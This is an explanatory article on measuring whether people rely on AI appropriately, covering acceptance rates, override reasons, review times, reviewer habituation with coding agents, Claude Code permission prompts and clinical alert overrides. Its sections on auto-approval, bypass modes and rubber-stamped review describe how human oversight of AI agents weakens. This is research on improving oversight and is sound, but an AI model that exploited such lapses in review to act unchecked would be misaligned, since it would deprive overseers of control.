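# Measuring whether people rely on AI appropriately: acceptance rates, override reasons and awareness probes

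## What appropriate reliance means and why products have to infer it

Appropriate reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting its outputs when they are correct and rejecting or correcting them when they are wrong. The idea comes from older research on automation, and researchers in human–computer interaction now apply it to systems that advise people on diagnoses, loans, forecasts and code. An organisation that leaves the final decision to a person usually expects that person to catch the system's errors, but the records a working product keeps are poor evidence of whether they do.

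Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company opens a water damage claim and sees an AI recommendation either to pay it or to refer it to an investigator. The handler reads the file, then accepts or overrides the recommendation. The product stores the recommendation and whether the handler accepted it, but not what the handler would have decided alone. At that point, nobody at the company knows whether the claim was honest.

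### Trust and reliance

Reliance is acting on an AI output, which is behaviour a product can observe. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that the system will help in an uncertain situation where a mistake would do harm. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank customer who may distrust an adviser and still conclude that the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser and turn down a particular proposal. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect the decision, which is why Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. For example, a handler with sixty files left in the day may accept recommendations from a system she does not trust.

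Questionnaires are therefore a weak substitute for observing what people do. In the experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on the system correlated at r = 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, which accounts for only 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues found that participants with higher trust accepted more correct advice when their first answer was wrong, but kept fewer of their correct first answers when the advice was wrong. Both effects were small (standardised coefficients of 0.06 and −0.05), and a trust survey would not detect either one.

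### Four possible results

Crossing the AI's correctness with the user's response gives four cells. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis, use a table of this shape:

| | User accepts the output | User rejects or corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output is correct** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI output is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

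In an insurance claims office, overreliance is accepting a recommendation to pay a fraudulent claim, and underreliance is sending an honest policyholder to an investigator despite a correct recommendation to pay. A team can measure overreliance with the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that users reject or correct, and underreliance with the false rejection rate, which is the share of correct outputs that they reject. The team needs both rates because a handler who overrides every recommendation has a perfect catch rate but also rejects all the correct ones.

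The table shows results but not their causes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of the experimental literature, traces overreliance to a belief that the system is superior. That belief develops through automation bias (the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or contrary evidence) or through complacency (checking a system less because it usually works). Underreliance can come from a general aversion to algorithms or from confidence in one's own skill.

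Overreliance can persist even when AI advice comes with an explanation. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) overrode 40.0 per cent of wrong advice when it came without an explanation and 37.7 per cent when it came with one, a difference well within chance. Explanations did raise the overall share of appropriate decisions, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Because people got no better at rejecting wrong advice, that gain had to come from accepting more of the correct advice, which a single score for "appropriate reliance" would not have shown.

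One fair objection to grading people by outcomes is that it can penalise sensible decisions. Passi and colleagues take up an example from Fok and Weld, in which a person is right 60 per cent of the time and an AI 99.999 per cent. An unsure person who accepts the AI's answer has acted sensibly even on the rare occasion when it is wrong, yet the table counts that case as overreliance. Under Fok and Weld's alternative, which they call strategy-graded, acceptance is appropriate if it made sense given how well each party could be expected to perform. The objection seems decisive when judging one handler on one claim. The outcome count is still useful over several hundred claims, because it measures how many errors get through, whoever is to blame. Some of those errors may have been impossible to catch. Schemmer and colleagues separate systematic errors, which a person can learn to recognise, from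 random ones with no pattern, and for that reason they regard a perfect score as a theoretical goal.

The table also requires that somebody knows the correct answer and that each output is wholly right or wholly wrong. These assumptions are tolerable for outputs such as "pay" or "refer", but they fit poorly with a generated summary or with forty lines of code of which three are faulty.

### What the user thought first

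A handler who accepts a correct recommendation is counted in the top left cell even if she had reached the same answer before looking at it. Agreement can therefore be very high even when the AI has changed nothing. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed four diagnostic studies with 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions. Agreement with the AI reached 81 per cent, but the AI's influence on the quality of decisions varied considerably between studies. In the MRI readings, clinicians' attachment to their own first answers undercut much of the possible benefit.

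Experimenters deal with this by changing the order of events. In a sequential design the participant decides, sees the advice, and decides again. In a concurrent design the advice is there from the start and the participant decides once. Only the sequential design captures a first judgement, and with it Schemmer and colleagues define two ratios. They set aside every case in which the first judgement and the advice agreed, because nobody can tell there whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves; *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) applies the same restriction. The disagreements that remain are of two kinds, and each gets its own ratio:

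$$\text{Relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the user was first wrong, the AI right, and the user ends right}}{\text{all cases where the user was first wrong and the AI right}}$$

$$\text{Relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the user was first right, the AI wrong, and the user ends right}}{\text{all cases where the user was first right and the AI wrong}}$$

Suppose the handler works through 200 claims in this way, with these (invented) results:

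| First judgement | AI recommendation | Claims | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 24 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 20 out of 40, or 50 per cent. Relative self-reliance is 24 out of 30, or 80 per cent. The handler alone would have decided 150 claims correctly, and the AI alone 160. Together they decide 164 correctly, four more than the AI alone, because the handler resisted 24 wrong recommendations but also rejected 20 correct ones. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person with the AI does better than either would alone, whatever the two ratios are.

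The handler's first judgement also separates two kinds of case in the overreliance cell. Of the 16 wrong recommendations she accepted, she had first reached the right answer in six and would have been wrong without the AI in the other ten. Both kinds may lose the company the same amount, but a remedy for the six, such as slowing her down, would not help with the ten, because she lacks the knowledge to see the error.

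Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 200 crowd workers who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was wrong on half. Without explanations, participants switched from a wrong first answer to correct AI advice 29.59 per cent of the time (relative AI reliance) and kept a correct first answer despite wrong advice 71.87 per cent of the time (relative self-reliance). They therefore kept wrong first answers about as often as correct ones, which suggests that they mostly stuck with whatever they had said first. This weakens the case for interpreting the second figure, as Schemmer and colleagues do, as evidence that people could recognise wrong advice. Unaided accuracy was 55.5 per cent, close to guessing, so participants had little knowledge to help them tell good advice from bad.

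One ratio can also rise while the other falls. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features alone, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. If only relative AI reliance had been reported, the examples would have looked like an improvement.

All this depends on having the person's first judgement, made before they see the AI's advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally assumes access to it, because without it there is no benchmark for how well the person and the AI could do if their information were combined perfectly. But collecting it can affect how people use the advice, since someone who has already worked through a case may check the advice more carefully or cling to their first answer. Schemmer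 and colleagues concede that such anchoring could have produced their low figure for relative AI reliance, and they describe the measure as an approximation of real behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues chose the concurrent design instead, partly because many real decisions include no independent human judgement before the AI appears.

### Where the evidence comes from

Raees and Papangelis started from 729 search results and kept the 22 peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. They found no standard method. Ten studies scored only the final decision against the AI's correctness, ten used the user's first judgement as Schemmer and colleagues do, and two assessed whether the AI's influence on the user helped or harmed. Sixteen studies reported plain accuracy, thirteen a measure of overreliance, and only eight a measure of underreliance.

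The schemes differ in what they count as well as in vocabulary. The ten claims above in which handler and AI were both wrong from the start are overreliance on the first scheme but do not count on the second. Overreliance for the whole batch is 40 per cent if it means the share of wrong recommendations accepted (16 of 40), but under 9 per cent by a formula in the review's appendix, which divides the six abandoned right answers by all 70 initial disagreements. Definitions of "correct AI reliance" vary too. Passi and colleagues measure it as agreement with correct outputs, which gives the handler 87.5 per cent, while the ratio from Schemmer and colleagues gives her 50. Comparing two published figures therefore requires checking what each one divides by.

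The settings also differ greatly from a claims office. Twenty of the 22 studies used a sequential design and four used a concurrent one, with some using both. Twenty recruited novices, mostly crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Most measured one-off encounters with tasks that had a fixed right answer, and Raees and Papangelis list generative AI and change over time among the gaps in the research. The experiments therefore provide good definitions and a warning that people often fail to tell right advice from wrong, but no catch rate that an insurer could apply to handlers with ten years in the job who see the same system every day.

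### What a product can see

An insurer that wants its own figure seldom has a record of the handler's first judgement, because the recommendation appears as soon as the handler opens the claim. It could get one by asking handlers to commit to an answer before every recommendation, but that would add work to each file and change the behaviour the company set out to measure.

The other obstacle is that the correct answer comes late or never, and whether it comes can depend on what the user decided. If the handler refers a claim, an investigator will reach a verdict within weeks, but if the handler pays a fraudulent claim, the fraud may never come to light. A demand forecaster has to wait for the quarter to end. A doctor who dismisses an AI's warning may not order the test that would have settled the matter. A programmer who accepts a coding assistant's suggestion may not find a defect in it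 until after release, by which time several people have edited the code. The user of an agent, a system that carries out a chain of actions by itself, may approve a finished result without having seen the step that went wrong.

For the 200 claims, then, the log would hold only the column totals of the four-cell table, 156 acceptances and 44 overrides. The company would have to infer how those totals divide into rows. It would also have no standard to compare them with. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have not agreed on a normal acceptance rate.

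Three measures can help a company infer whether users rely on its AI appropriately. The acceptance rate is the share of AI outputs shown that users accept, and is calculated directly from product logs. An override-with-reason adds the user's explanation of why an output was unacceptable. An awareness probe is a brief test inside the product that either asks the user about a real output or presents an output known to be wrong and records whether the user catches it. In ordinary cases, none of these measures provides the correct answer, so the company also needs evidence from later outcomes or independent review to determine whether the user or the AI was right.

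## What acceptance rates show and hide

The acceptance rate for the claims is 156 out of 200, or 78 per cent. The rate is easy to calculate, but two companies can get very different rates from the same behaviour if they define "shown" or "accepted" differently.

### What the log has to record

In code completion, the tool displays a suggestion at the cursor, and the programmer presses tab to insert it. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) divides accepted suggestions by shown ones to get an accept rate, and uses a separate cancel rate for explicit dismissals, such as pressing escape or moving the cursor. If a programmer keeps typing without doing either, these rates don't show whether she read the suggestion and thought it wrong or never looked at it.

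An acceptance rate also depends on whether it counts suggestions that people insert and then change. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) logged what students did with each suggestion in Clover, a completion tool they built for programming students. They count a suggestion as accepted if the student inserts it and leaves it alone, or types it out by hand, and as rejected if the student inserts it and immediately edits it. In a lab session with 55 students, the average student accepted 18.4 suggestions by this definition, inserted and edited another 17.7, inserted and deleted 0.6, and ignored 36.3. That gives an acceptance rate of about 25 per cent. The rate would be about 50 per cent if every suggestion that entered the file counted as accepted.

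The same ambiguity arises whenever an output is more than a yes or no. A claims handler may accept a recommendation to pay but cut the amount from £4,000 to £3,200, and a demand planner may change a forecast of 1,000 units to 1,020. An analyst can decide later how large a change counts as an override, but only if the log includes both the original output and the final version, rather than just a flag marked "accepted".

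Agents add further possibilities, because some of their work never comes before a person at all. Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, a proposal for measuring an organisation's uptake of AI from its usage logs, lists five dispositions, meaning five things that can become of an agent's work:

| Disposition | What it would mean in the claims office |
|---|---|
| Completed without review | The system pays the claim and nobody looks at it |
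| Reviewed and accepted | The handler reads the file and approves the recommendation |
| Overridden | The handler substitutes her own decision |
| Escalated | The system passes the claim to a person because its rules require it |
| Abandoned | The handler gives up partway and starts again by hand |

A log that records only whether a payment went through would merge the top two rows, although a person exercised judgement in just one of them. Which row is a good sign depends on the system's design. Young points out that unreviewed work may mean people are bypassing the review in a system built for human review, but is the intended result in a system built to run alone. The list omits work that a user accepts after editing, or accepts and then reverses a week later. A company that adopted the list would need to add both, with dates.

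Young specifies these dispositions but has not implemented or tested them, and gives two reasons. First, software can recognise an override only by linking a later human action to an earlier AI output, and production systems often do not record that link. For example, a handler who accepts a recommendation in the morning and corrects the payment from another screen in the afternoon may leave two unrelated entries. Second, no one has published figures on how often each disposition occurs, so a simulation could only recover numbers its author had made up.

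Even with better logging, Young's scheme can't always distinguish successful delegation from rubber-stamping. In both patterns, much work completes without review. Young describes the pattern as successful delegation when people also call on the agent less, and as rubber-stamping when review rates also fall. A company could easily see both changes at once, and would then have to check whether the unreviewed work was any good to tell which pattern it had.

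### The arithmetic behind the rate

Suppose the logging is perfect and users look at every output. Let $q$ be the share of outputs that are correct, $f$ the false rejection rate and $c$ the catch rate. Users accept a share $1-f$ of the correct outputs and a share $1-c$ of the wrong ones, so the acceptance rate $A$ is

$$A = q(1-f) + (1-q)(1-c)$$

The log records only $A$. Even a company that has audited its AI and knows $q$ has one equation with two unknowns, which are the rates that define appropriate reliance.

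Take two teams (invented) that each receive 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are correct:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted, of 900 | 880 | 837 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 100 | 50 | 93 |
| **Acceptance rate** | **93%** | **93%** |
| False rejection rate | 2.2% | 7% |
| Catch rate | 50% | 7% |

Team B accepts 93 per cent of both correct and wrong outputs. It would get the same result by rejecting roughly every fourteenth output without reading any of them. Team A accepts 43 fewer errors than Team B and rejects 43 fewer correct outputs. The two teams look identical on a dashboard because each made 70 overrides. They differ only in override accuracy, the share of those overrides that were right.

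The equation does put limits on what is possible. Users cannot catch more errors than they reject outputs, and the same goes for false rejections, so

$$c \le \frac{1-A}{1-q} \qquad \text{and} \qquad f \le \frac{1-A}{q}$$

If users accept 93 per cent of an AI's outputs and 90 per cent of the outputs are correct, the false rejection rate is at most 7.8 per cent, but the catch rate could be anywhere from zero to 70 per cent. A high acceptance rate is therefore decent evidence against widespread underreliance but poor evidence about overreliance, which is usually the more serious problem. Sometimes, though, the acceptance rate is high enough to reveal overreliance by itself. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time and users accept 97 per cent of its outputs, they are accepting at least 70 per cent of its errors.

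Rearranging the equation shows what happens when the AI changes:

$$A = (1-c) + q(c-f)$$

If users keep the same habits, a change in accuracy moves the acceptance rate by that change multiplied by $c-f$. If a bad update cut accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent, Team A's acceptance rate would drop to about 88 per cent and Team B's would stay at 93. It is a bad sign if the rate does not move when the company knows the AI has become worse, though new errors may be harder to spot than old ones, in which case $c$ falls too. Inferring the cause from a change in the rate is much weaker, because a rise could come from a better AI or from less careful users, and the log would look the same.

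### Edits and retained code

In code completion, acceptance became a measure of productivity. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, matched 2,047 survey responses from users of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to their usage logs. Users accepted 27 per cent of the suggestions they saw. Acceptance rate correlated more strongly with how productive users felt (0.24) than any other usage measure did, including measures of whether the accepted code was still there between 30 seconds and ten minutes later.

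A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation. Ziegler and colleagues cautiously recommended acceptance rate for coarse-grained monitoring, but *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* cites their finding as a strong correlation. The survey measured perceived productivity, and a programmer can feel productive while accepting bugs. The rate also depends on which suggestions the tool's developers choose to display. A stricter filter that holds back doubtful suggestions will raise acceptance even if nobody reads more carefully.

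Checking what happens to code after programmers accept it seems to improve on acceptance rates alone, because it picks up second thoughts. A programmer who accepts a suggestion and later deletes it has wasted time on both steps. GitHub uses such a measure. Its *The road to better completions* reports that new Copilot models brought a 20 per cent increase in "accepted and retained characters" and a 12 per cent higher acceptance rate.

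But retained code also includes errors that nobody noticed. Retention is acceptance measured later, so the same equation applies, with $c$ now including the errors that people caught in the meantime. In *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025), a study of Amazon's completion tool, the share of suggested code lines that appeared in participants' final files rose from 39 per cent in the first task to 58 in the second and 66 in the third. *Cracking CodeWhisperer* interprets the rise as a sign that participants had grown more confident in the tool. That confidence may have been justified, or participants may have stopped checking the suggestions, and the retention figures are consistent with either explanation.

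Low retention is also hard to interpret. Participants in *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026) eventually changed 74 per cent of the generated code they had committed to their projects, on average 15 days after committing it. The changed code was not necessarily wrong, since programmers also rewrite good code when requirements change.

Human code from the same projects is a baseline for that ordinary rewriting. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines that developers had merged into 215 open-source repositories through pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project reviews before adopting. With each pull request weighted equally, agent lines lasted longer than human lines. The hazard ratio was 0.83, so at any given moment an agent line was about 17 per cent less likely to change.

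In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) reanalysed their data from this earlier study in 88 ways to see how much the result depended on their analytical choices. For agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, the choices changed the size of the effect but rarely its direction. For Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks alone, the choices determined whether a difference appeared. Across repositories, Devin's code appeared to change sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses that treated every line as independent. When the analyses allowed for lines in the same repository tending to change together, only three of the 22 showed a difference, no more than when the labels were shuffled.

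Seemingly minor choices about which files to include can change the result substantially. When the earlier study included third-party and machine-generated files, the share of human lines that had changed rose from 30 to 50 per cent, because regenerating such a file alters every line in it. A team that computed retention without excluding those files would mostly be measuring changes made by its build process.

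Counting only corrective edits would come closer to measuring whether the AI was wrong. Xia and Miller, whose study Rahman and colleagues summarise, found that agent code disappeared at about the same rate as human code but attracted more bug fixes. That result depends on how software classifies the edits, and simple keyword rules do this badly. In the earlier study, a loose search for "auth", meant to identify security work, also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commit messages. This was largely why 29.7 per cent of edits to agent code were classified as preventive, against 18.8 per cent for human code.

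The maker of a coding tool may be unable to measure how much of the tool's code users keep. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and states that its data don't show whether anyone later used the code or threw it away. The customer's version history has that information, so the customer usually has to do the measurement.

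Outside programming, the counterpart of retention is what happens after the user accepts a recommendation. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nkoom (2026) proposes counting a recommendation in AI-assisted home search as accepted when the user saves, shares or tours the listing as recommended, and comparing that rate with how well buyers say the home matched once they have visited it. Nkoom gives no data, but the comparison is sensible. An insurer could similarly compare its acceptance rate with the share of accepted recommendations that handlers or auditors later reopen, although that share would miss any fraud that nobody suspects.

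### Review time

A product can also log how long the user took. If a handler approves a forty-page file two seconds after opening it, she did not read it then. Times that short are useful evidence, but longer times are much less useful.

In the Clover study, students took an average of 12.2 seconds to first act after a suggestion appeared. Hutchison and colleagues included deliberately misleading suggestions and counted how many each student accepted. Students who took longer accepted somewhat fewer of them, but the correlation (−0.26) is about as large as chance could produce in a sample of 55. Slower students also did slightly worse on the programming task (−0.17). Students may be slow because they are reading carefully, but also because they are confused or talking to a classmate.

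People who accept a suggestion quickly may also check it afterwards, which the delay before acceptance doesn't measure. Students with shorter delays tended to run their code more often (the correlation between delay and frequency of runs was −0.47), and Hutchison and colleagues suggest that some accepted first and tested afterwards. That strategy works well for a single line of code but is a terrible one for a payment that the company cannot get back.

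How often students accepted suggestions with the tab key was a much better predictor, correlating at 0.73 with the share of misleading suggestions they accepted. Part of this correlation is built in, because a student who accepts almost everything will also accept the misleading suggestions, and those acceptances count towards the acceptance rate. The correlation also doesn't measure the harm from rejecting good suggestions. Heavy use of the tab key is a reason to look more closely at a user, but it doesn't establish that the user relies on the AI inappropriately.

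### Reviewers who approve more with experience

Following the same people over time lets each person serve as their own baseline. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of coding agents' pull requests, made over about seven months of 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. It divided each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Approvals rose from 30.1 per cent of reviews in the earlier half to 36.8 per cent in the later half.

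Between the first and last tenth of reviewers' experience, comments on specific lines also fell by 22 per cent, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the share of reviews that requested changes halved, from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 in the later half. Yu and colleagues think the pull requests waited longer in a queue and then got a shorter inspection. They may well be right, but they did not measure how long reviewers spent reading.

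Their preferred explanation is habituation, the decline in attention to something that is repeated and seldom matters. They tested it against several alternatives:

- **Calendar time.** In a separate regression for each reviewer, experience predicted approval and the date contributed little. This is weaker than it sounds, because a person's fiftieth review always comes later than her tenth, which leaves the regression little with which to separate the two.
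- **Easier work.** The median size of pull requests stayed flat. Size is a rough guide to difficulty and no guide to correctness.
- **General leniency.** Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June, so reviewers had not simply become easier to please.
- **One agent improving.** Among people who reviewed more than one agent, approval rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Codex and Devin, between 8.7 and 9.8 percentage points, although Yu and colleagues warn that the sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

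None of these checks rules out that the agents' code improved. All four agents in the comparison received updates during 2025. Better code would raise approval of agent pull requests without affecting human ones, would do so for several agents at once, and would leave reviewers with less to comment on. It would also produce the pattern Yu and colleagues emphasize, that reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.556), because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong approves the request without commenting.

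If reviewers' catch and false rejection rates stayed the same, the acceptance equation implies that the share of pull requests that deserved approval rose by at least 6.7 percentage points, and by more if the reviewers were imperfect judges. Seven months of updates could plausibly have produced this improvement. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality, and that the rise in approvals would be rational if the code got better. Their study is good evidence that reviewers changed their behaviour, but checking whether they now miss more defects would require defect records for the code they approved.

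### Permission prompts and agents that run unattended

With agents, users can also change how often the product asks them anything. Claude Code's default at the start of 2026 was to request permission before each action, and a user could switch to approving everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how this changed with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full auto-approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. Taken alone, this looks like growing complacency. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent's next stop.)

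Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. It also gives reasons for doubt: experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input, and the default settings push newcomers towards approving step by step. If experienced users' turns are also longer, they could interrupt more per turn without watching each action more closely. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, each prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions, against five for a novice, but expertise in that study meant command of the task, not time spent with the product.

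The number of interruptions is a poor measure of how many errors users catch. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for interruptions. In 32 per cent of them, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped the agent because they already had what they needed.

Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and it takes this to suggest that many of them click through by reflex. The rate alone does not support that inference, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a flawless reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of them. Anthropic has better evidence from a separate experiment, which showed 1,053 paid testers a planted dangerous command. It also has a commercial interest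 in the conclusion, since the article announces that an automated check will replace most of the prompts.

The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they are evidently willing to say no. But people also reject plans because they have changed their minds about what to build or want to see another option, so the rejection rate doesn't show how many of the plans were faulty.

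The 97 per cent figure also covers only the prompts that appeared. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62 per cent of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

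Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 600 run under such rules and 400 produce a prompt, and the user approves 388 of the 400. The approval rate is 97 per cent, but the user has approved only 388 of the 1,000 actions. The 600 that ran without a prompt belong in Young's category of work completed without review. The rules may be sensible if they cover harmless commands and leave the prompts for risky ones. The remaining prompts then contain a higher share of bad commands, so an equally careful user will approve a smaller share of them. A team that compares approval rates between users or months therefore needs to report, next to each rate, the share of the agent's actions that produced a prompt.

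## Asking users why they override the AI

Team A and Team B have the same acceptance rate, but Team A was right in 50 of its 70 overrides and Team B in only seven. Asking users why they disagreed would help the company decide what to fix, because a wrong recommendation, a missing document and a badly timed prompt need different fixes. The company could not tell the two teams apart from these answers alone, because users who are wrong to override the AI can give reasons as easily as users who are right.

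### What an override record contains

Suppose the AI recommends referring a water damage claim to an investigator, with a displayed confidence of 82 per cent, and the handler pays it instead. A record of that override would grow in five steps:

| Step | What the product stores | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event that counts as an override | The handler chooses "pay" against "refer" |
| Context | The file as it stood, the model version, the output, the displayed confidence and the user's own decision | Version 4.2, "refer", 82 per cent, paid £4,000 |
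| Reason | One choice from a short list | "The AI lacked information I have" |
| Free text | An optional comment | "Plumber's invoice came by post today" |
| Adjudication | A later verdict on who was right, with its date and source | Audit in March: honest claim |

The product needs a definition of what triggers the question, because the trigger determines who gets asked. For edited outputs, it needs a rule, set in advance, for how large a change counts. If a handler reverses a payment later, the question has to appear on the screen where she reverses it. A coding assistant can't sensibly ask about every completion a programmer ignores, but it can ask when she rejects an agent's plan or undoes its changes. Programmers often give their reasons anyway in their next instruction to the agent, and a company can classify those messages without asking anything.

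The product has to save the context at the moment of the override. If the company updates the model in June and a reviewer reruns the claim in July, she may see a different recommendation from the one the handler rejected. She may also see documents that arrived after the decision, which would make the handler look careless or the AI's recommendation look poor.

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) set out a similar record in *Learning from Disagreement* for AI systems that advise clinicians on chronic disease. It shows whether the clinician accepted, modified or rejected the recommendation, and has room for the patient's outcome. They also want the product to record what the clinician did instead, because otherwise there is nothing to compare a rejected recommendation with. Modifications are especially informative. If a doctor keeps the recommended drug but halves the dose, the recommendation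 was nearly right, and the size of the change shows how far off it was.

### Four reasons and their repairs

A list of four reasons is short enough to read at a glance, and each one points to a different repair:

| Reason | In the claims office | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is wrong | The file describes a burst pipe and the AI treated it as a flood | Correct the model or rule and test it on similar cases |
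| The AI lacked information I have | The policyholder explained the delay by telephone | Get that information into the system |
| Policy or preference | The company pays claims under £500 without investigation | Build in the policy, or let users set the preference |
| Not relevant now | The handler opened the file only to correct an address | Change when the recommendation appears |

The difference between the first two reasons matters most if the company retrains its model on overrides. When a handler relies on a telephone call that the model has no record of, retraining on her decision teaches the model, often wrongly, to give a different answer to the same file. Singh and colleagues therefore use genuine disagreements to update the model's judgement, and overrides based on private information to decide what patient data to add.

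When users give "not relevant now" as their reason for an override, the problem can be the timing of the advice rather than its content. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert that asks doctors to verify a new patient's home medications. It fires when a doctor opens the process before the pharmacist has finished their part. The request is reasonable but comes too early, so rewriting its content would not help.

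Singh and colleagues add a fifth type of override, in which the user agrees with the recommendation but doubts their own ability to carry it out. In their example, a nurse practitioner two years out of training knows that guidelines recommend a heart failure drug, but he has never started a patient on it, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. A user like this needs help with the task, such as confirmation that the patient's kidney function is in the safe range and a suggested dosing schedule. Few people will tick a box that says "I don't know how to do this", so Singh and colleagues would infer this type mainly from patterns, such as one clinician repeatedly overriding recommendations in a single area. A softer option, such as "I would want support with this one", might still get some honest answers.

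This fifth type is also why a company shouldn't treat overrides as votes on whether a recommendation is correct. If 35 of 50 doctors reject a correct recommendation because they are unsure how to follow it, a system that learns from the majority will stop making it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. The mistake is hard to discover because nobody can override a recommendation that no longer appears, and the override rate will fall, which looks like an improvement.

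Singh and colleagues' remedy is to give more weight to capable clinicians, but they estimate capability partly from how well the model predicts a clinician's choices. A specialist who regularly has information the model lacks could therefore score as less capable. The researchers recognise this circularity and would check the finished model against patients' outcomes. They work at Altitude, a company that uses such a system, and have not yet published a validation of the framework.

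### Reasons in clinical alerts

Hospitals have the longest record of asking for override reasons. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software checks the order against the patient's record and may interrupt with a warning, for instance that the drug interacts with another the patient takes. The doctor can change the order or override the warning, and many systems ask for a reason when the doctor overrides it.

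Doctors override most drug safety alerts. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found override rates from 49 to 96 per cent. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (Felisberto and colleagues, 2024) pooled 16 articles and found a rate of 90 per cent. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a review that is still an unreviewed preprint, puts the average at 79.8 per cent.

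Neither average is a norm for a particular hospital. Felisberto and colleagues report an I² of 100 per cent, which means that practically all the variation between the studies reflects real differences rather than chance. A single rule can also have a large effect on the figure. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, a study of one teaching hospital, alerts about two types of blood thinner prescribed together made up 49.8 per cent of the very severe alerts.

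The reasons doctors give for overriding alerts explain little. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined records from Saudi Arabia. Doctors gave no reason for 37.7 per cent of overrides, and for another 43.3 per cent the reason was "physician approved override", which only repeats that an override took place. Of the free-text entries, 68 per cent were nonsense characters, which people type when they want to get past a box and don't expect anyone to read what they enter.

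Even sensible answers may not address whether the alert was right. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 of the 1,243 times it fired. They chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" 283 times, "will review chart" 188 times and "will discuss with patient" 179 times. These three options make up 88 per cent of the overrides, and all describe what the doctor plans to do next. O'Sullivan and colleagues criticise "will monitor", one of the most common reasons in the studies they reviewed, on the same grounds.

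Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, examined the lists of reasons that doctors choose from. Some of the options had nothing to do with drug interactions. With others, the doctor promised a later action, such as ordering a test, and then had to remember to take it. With some, the doctor left the matter to a colleague, who often couldn't see the note. A better design would turn a promised action into a button that carries it out. For example, doctors could postpone the blood pressure alert with a "remind me next visit" button, which they used in 182 firings. Choosing it also records "not relevant now" without a separate question.

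### Why dismissing an alert differs from reversing a recommendation

Young warns against using the 90 per cent figure to predict how often users will override an AI adviser, because the clinical rates count people dismissing interruptions, whereas overriding an agent reverses work that someone had delegated to it.

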